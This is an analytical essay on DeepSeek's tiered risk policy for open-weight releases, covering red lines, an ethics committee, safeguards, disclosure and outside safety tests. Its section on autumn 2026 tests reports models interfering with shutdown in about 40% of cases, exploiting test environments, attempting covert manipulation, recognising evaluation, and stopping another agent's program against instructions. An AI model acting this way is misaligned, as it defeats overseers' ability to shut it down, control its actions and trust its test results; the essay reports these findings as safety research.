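| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

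In a red-line analysis, staff judge how close the model's remaining risk is to a level the company will not accept. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

DeepSeek approves hosted service and open weights separately, so permission to offer a model on its website or API does not cover releasing its weights. When it plans to release a model's weights, it also tests the model without the hosted service's guardrails, which gives a much better picture of what people will download. 程 lists this test among the conditions for L2, but Yicai and the Beijing News describe it as applying to every planned open release, so L1 models probably undergo it too.

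If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. 凤凰网科技 reported that its options include pausing, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous ability.

### A model in all three tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model with the invented scores below. Each risk area has one score, though a single number probably can't sum up a whole area.

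| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Closed frontier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 60 | 80 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 40 | 60 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 60 | 75 | L2 |
| Cyberattacks | 85 | 70 | 85 | L3 |

In biology, the model has only to pass the ordinary assessment. L1 calls for no red-line analysis and no decision by the committee.

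For manipulation, DeepSeek must analyse how close the model is to a red line and apply its safeguards strictly, preferring those that still work after release. It must also test the model without guardrails and consider releasing it in stages. The ethics committee must then give explicit approval.

For cyberattack risks, DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless its analysis shows a safety margin that Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes as "sufficient".

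DeepSeek can't publish the model's biology capabilities without also publishing its hacking capabilities, so the cyberattack score determines what happens to the weights. The company could still offer the model through its own service if the service passed its separate assessment. It could also remove some of the hacking ability, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If that lowered the score from 85 to 75, the model would drop to L2.

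If a rival then released an open model that scored 70 for manipulation, DeepSeek's model would drop from L2 to L1, because its score of 66 would no longer be level with that of the strongest open model. DeepSeek's model would be as persuasive as before and have no new safeguards, but the committee would no longer have a reason to review its weights on account of manipulation.

Releasing a closed model can have a similar effect. If OpenAI launched a model that scored 95 for cyberattacks, DeepSeek's model, with its 85, would fall short of the closed frontier and drop from L3 to L2. This assumes that DeepSeek compares its model with the best closed model rather than a group of them.

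DeepSeek can reasonably defend this design. Once a more persuasive model is available to everyone, holding back a weaker one protects few people and loses the company users. The policy resembles the less burdensome, conditional promise in the earlier calculation, which applied only when no rival open model was as strong.

It also shares that promise's weakness, because one careless company that openly released a very dangerous model would lower the tier of every weaker DeepSeek model. The only remaining barrier would be DeepSeek's general promise not to release a model whose risk it considers unacceptable. That promise also applies at L1, but without the red-line analysis or the committee, it depends on whoever carries out the ordinary assessment.

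The tiers are also ambiguous if an open model overtakes the closed ones. A DeepSeek model that scored between the two would be below the strongest open model, which suggests L1, but above the closed frontier, which suggests L3. The cautious choice would be L3.

### Thresholds without numbers

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. Google's threshold for cyberattacks also has no number and depends on harm "at severe scale", while Cohere and NVIDIA published frameworks without capability thresholds.

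More unusually, DeepSeek compares a model with other public models at the start of its assessment, and the result determines how much further analysis the model gets. Google sets its threshold against a world without generative AI, and considers what other public models can do only later, when it judges the remaining risk. L2 and L3 have fixed red lines in DeepSeek's policy, but L1 doesn't.

Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek has chosen the right tier. They don't know which tests it will use for the comparison. On Moonshot's hacking test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash beat the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4.7 points, but another test might reverse the order. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's own earlier releases count as open models. If they do, a DeepSeek release could help place the company's next model in L1.

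### Safeguards that stay with the weights

DeepSeek describes its safeguards in three layers. It checks where its training data comes from, filters that data, and trains the model to behave safely. It adds guardrails to its hosted service. For open releases, it publishes a model card, sets terms of use that cover the four risks, and monitors public reports and research for problems after release.

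The measures for open releases are the weakest. A model card can warn careful users but can't stop an attacker, and DeepSeek can't recall the files if it later finds a problem through monitoring. Criminals would probably ignore the terms of use, which are also puzzling because DeepSeek mostly uses the permissive MIT licence. The company may plan to add separate conditions or change the licence for riskier models.

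The instruction to prefer safeguards that keep working after release is better, because it directs effort towards the training data and the model itself. But DeepSeek does not specify which dangerous material it will leave out. Tencent and Moonshot were more concrete when they cut cybersecurity data from their models.

DeepSeek's tests without guardrails also don't measure the worst case, because the model keeps its safety training. OpenAI ran a stronger test on gpt-oss by first retraining the model for dangerous tasks, and DeepSeek is not known to have promised to do the same.

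DeepSeek also commits to protecting its models' weights from theft and unauthorised release. This used to matter less because the company gave its main models away, but under the new policy it may hold weights that it has decided are too dangerous to publish.

### The ethics committee

The committee that oversees the policy has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. The members come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. ChinaTechNews reported that the company also keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from the teams that manage releases.

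This is more detail than Google gives about its "appropriate governance function". But some of the committee's members run products that depend on new releases, and they may not want to vote for a long delay. It is also unknown whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, can overrule the committee.

DeepSeek invites outside experts only when it thinks they are needed. China's general ethics rules require at least one member from outside the organisation, so the company may have to add one unless it meets that requirement another way. A permanent outside member would be a small but useful check.

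The reports mention the committee's veto only for open-weight releases. A hosted L3 model might therefore go on sale without the committee's approval, though it would still have to pass the assessment for hosted service.

The policy may also leave a gap for models that DeepSeek uses only internally. DeepSeek presents the policy as covering a model's whole life, but its tiers control public release. A model that improves itself could cause harm before its release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at its highest threshold, and a sample framework in METR (2025) includes separate risk reports on internal use. The sample also has sections on how soon a developer expects to reach higher tiers and what should lead it to reassess the framework.

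### What outsiders will be able to check

DeepSeek has promised one new disclosure with each general-purpose model. In the model card, the company must state that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain its release decision.

This is probably the policy's most useful commitment for the public. If the next model card has no statement, or a statement without reasons, anyone can see that DeepSeek has broken its promise. The commitment could change a good deal, since SemiAnalysis found that very few Chinese models had a safety result by the time they launched.

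But the statement is only a summary. DeepSeek keeps the record of an L3 model's safety margin internal and does not promise to publish its full analysis. A reader might learn that DeepSeek considered the margin sufficient, but not how large it was or how staff measured it. ChinaTechNews noted that organisations subject to rules such as the EU's AI Act may still have to test the downloaded weights themselves before using them in high-risk work.

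It is reasonable to keep some of the analysis private, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen could help an attacker. DeepSeek could let an outside auditor read the whole analysis and publish a conclusion, but it has not committed to doing so. A model card will mention any outside tests, but the company is not obliged to commission them.

DeepSeek has also not published the full policy, which 每日经济新闻 describes as an internal framework. It may answer some of the questions about hosted models and internal use, or contain exceptions.

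Yicai questioned whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek had not yet faced that choice in public under the policy when it published the summary. How it handles the first L3 model will be better evidence of whether it keeps its promises than the policy's wording.

### DeepSeek's case for open weights

DeepSeek says the policy's aim is to manage the risks of open releases while keeping their value, and that openness is not itself a risk. It argues that open weights speed up academic research and economic innovation, let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and allow users to keep their data on their own machines. It adds that defenders can adapt an open model to their needs, so that society depends less on a few closed systems that could all fail.

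The argument about data is the strongest. A hospital or bank can run the downloaded model without sending any records to DeepSeek, and no closed service offers quite that. The argument about dependence is also serious, because a government can't switch off a copy that is already on a user's own server. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, anyone relying on that model needed a replacement.

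The release also benefits defenders. ChinaTechNews reported that DeepSeek expects open weights to help security teams run models locally and help other developers build safety tools. But attackers also get a permanent copy, and which side gains more probably differs between the four risks. A good hacking model can help people find and repair flaws, while there is no equally quick remedy for a new pathogen.

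The argument that open weights allow outside inspection has mattered less in practice than it might seem. In autumn 2026 two Chinese groups published safety tests of DeepSeek's models, but both used an API, which they could also have done with a closed model. With the open weights, they could have retrained the models or examined their internals, which might have taught them more.

DeepSeek's position is therefore reasonable for models well behind the open frontier, but harder to defend for models at that frontier. The policy accounts for this by making L2 and L3 more demanding. DeepSeek may offer its most capable future models only through its own service, in which case foreign users could not keep their data private by running the models themselves.

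### Two sets of tests in autumn 2026

The assessment of V4 Pro that DeepSeek commissioned came out a week before the policy and looks much like a trial run for it. Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails in five areas, which match DeepSeek's four if chemistry and biology count as one.

DeepSeek had no say over the findings, but it chose the tester, Concordia AI, which helped write the red lines that DeepSeek now uses. It would be better if another organisation tested the next model.

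The testers checked whether V4 Pro might have seen the benchmark questions in training, and read its logs for refusals and shortcuts. The model sometimes searched for the answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Few of these attempts amounted to actual shortcuts, but Concordia AI thought the tendency deserved further attention.

V4 Pro knew a lot of chemistry, though other models did better on frontier reasoning and hazardous compounds. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It had also become much more reluctant to argue for harmful positions, but was still clearly less reluctant than the other models.

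With guardrails on, V4 Pro was as safe as comparable open models or safer.

Under the new policy, these results would probably put V4 Pro in L1 in every area, because its dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open model. DeepSeek could then release the weights after an ordinary assessment, without asking the committee. Yet Concordia AI warned that a less capable model is not necessarily less risky to deploy.

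Yicai describes L1 as comparing capabilities, while 程 describes it as comparing risk. V4 Pro's weak resistance to jailbreaks could push it into L2 if DeepSeek compares overall risk, but would not change its tier if DeepSeek compares capabilities.

An October 2026 Reuters story about DeepSeek's safety describes different tests, although one figure is almost identical. AsiaOne reported that Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of a newer, smaller model.

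| | Fangcun AI | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4.1 Flash-1017 | V4 Pro 0813 |
| Results public | 28 October 2026 | 26 November 2026 |
| DeepSeek's part | No funding, free computing or special access | Commissioned and paid for the tests |
| Interfered with shutdown | 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent | 40% of relevant cases without guardrails |
| Under other conditions | 2% when told explicitly to allow shutdown | 12% with guardrails |

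Fangcun AI got its lower figure by changing the instructions, and Concordia AI got its lower figure by turning on the guardrails, so the table doesn't show that clear instructions work better than guardrails. Fangcun AI's model, like V4 Pro, often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, which makes all four percentages uncertain.

Still, the two groups reached similar conclusions independently. Fangcun AI also saw its model stop another agent's program to free up memory, after the model had been told not to interfere with it. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on these findings. Five weeks later, it listed loss of control among its four main risks.

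### What happened before publication

DeepSeek published the policy almost two years after signing the domestic commitments, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) had welcomed as a sign of consensus with Western developers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 September | TC260 releases version 3.0 of its framework, with stronger warnings about open models and loss of control |
| September and November | The American and Chinese governments hold talks on AI |
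| 28 October | Reuters reports Fangcun AI's tests |
| Late October to mid-November | Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba describe measures against misuse |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes its safety measures, including a pause in training |
| 19 November | Yicai reports that 31 backers have emerged for DeepSeek's funding round |
| 26 November | Concordia AI publishes its assessment |
| 30 November | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a speed limit on AI that improves itself |
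| 3 December | DeepSeek publishes its policy summary |

The events of the last few days almost certainly did not prompt the policy, because DeepSeek would have needed more time to set up a committee, agree on the tiers and write the document. Concordia AI's work must also have begun well before its publication date, so DeepSeek was probably interested in these risks by early autumn at the latest.

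The timing fits fairly well with the explanation that DeepSeek was responding to state expectations. DeepSeek had eleven weeks to respond to the new version of TC260's guidance, and the talks with Washington made frontier risks more prominent for Chinese officials. Axios reported that the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI after the September summit. But the other eight leading developers saw the same guidance and talks.

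New funding is a possible explanation more specific to DeepSeek. In 2025, DIGITIMES reported experts' view that Chinese companies kept quiet about AI risks partly to avoid damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, said that OpenAI and Anthropic published risk reports partly to support their fundraising. If DeepSeek's prospective investors valued such disclosures, publishing a policy would have become more attractive as the company was raising money. However, the listings of Zhipu and MiniMax suggest that investors don't always ask for one.

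The measures by Chinese rivals fit the competition explanation. Once Moonshot had weakened its model's hacking capabilities and Alibaba had kept its flagship closed, DeepSeek had less to lose by promising some restraint. Its relative tiers further reduced what it stood to lose. DeepSeek may also have needed a policy more than before, because a company whose models approach the open frontier can't keep pointing to stronger models that are already public.

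Content-security law explains the timing least well. The main content rules had been in place for some time, and nothing in the table changed them. These rules may help explain why DeepSeek tested mostly for other things in earlier years, but not why it published a policy in December.

DeepSeek may also have started work on the policy much earlier. If it had begun by the time of its reported internal evaluation in 2025, the events of autumn 2026 could have affected only the publication date or some of the wording.
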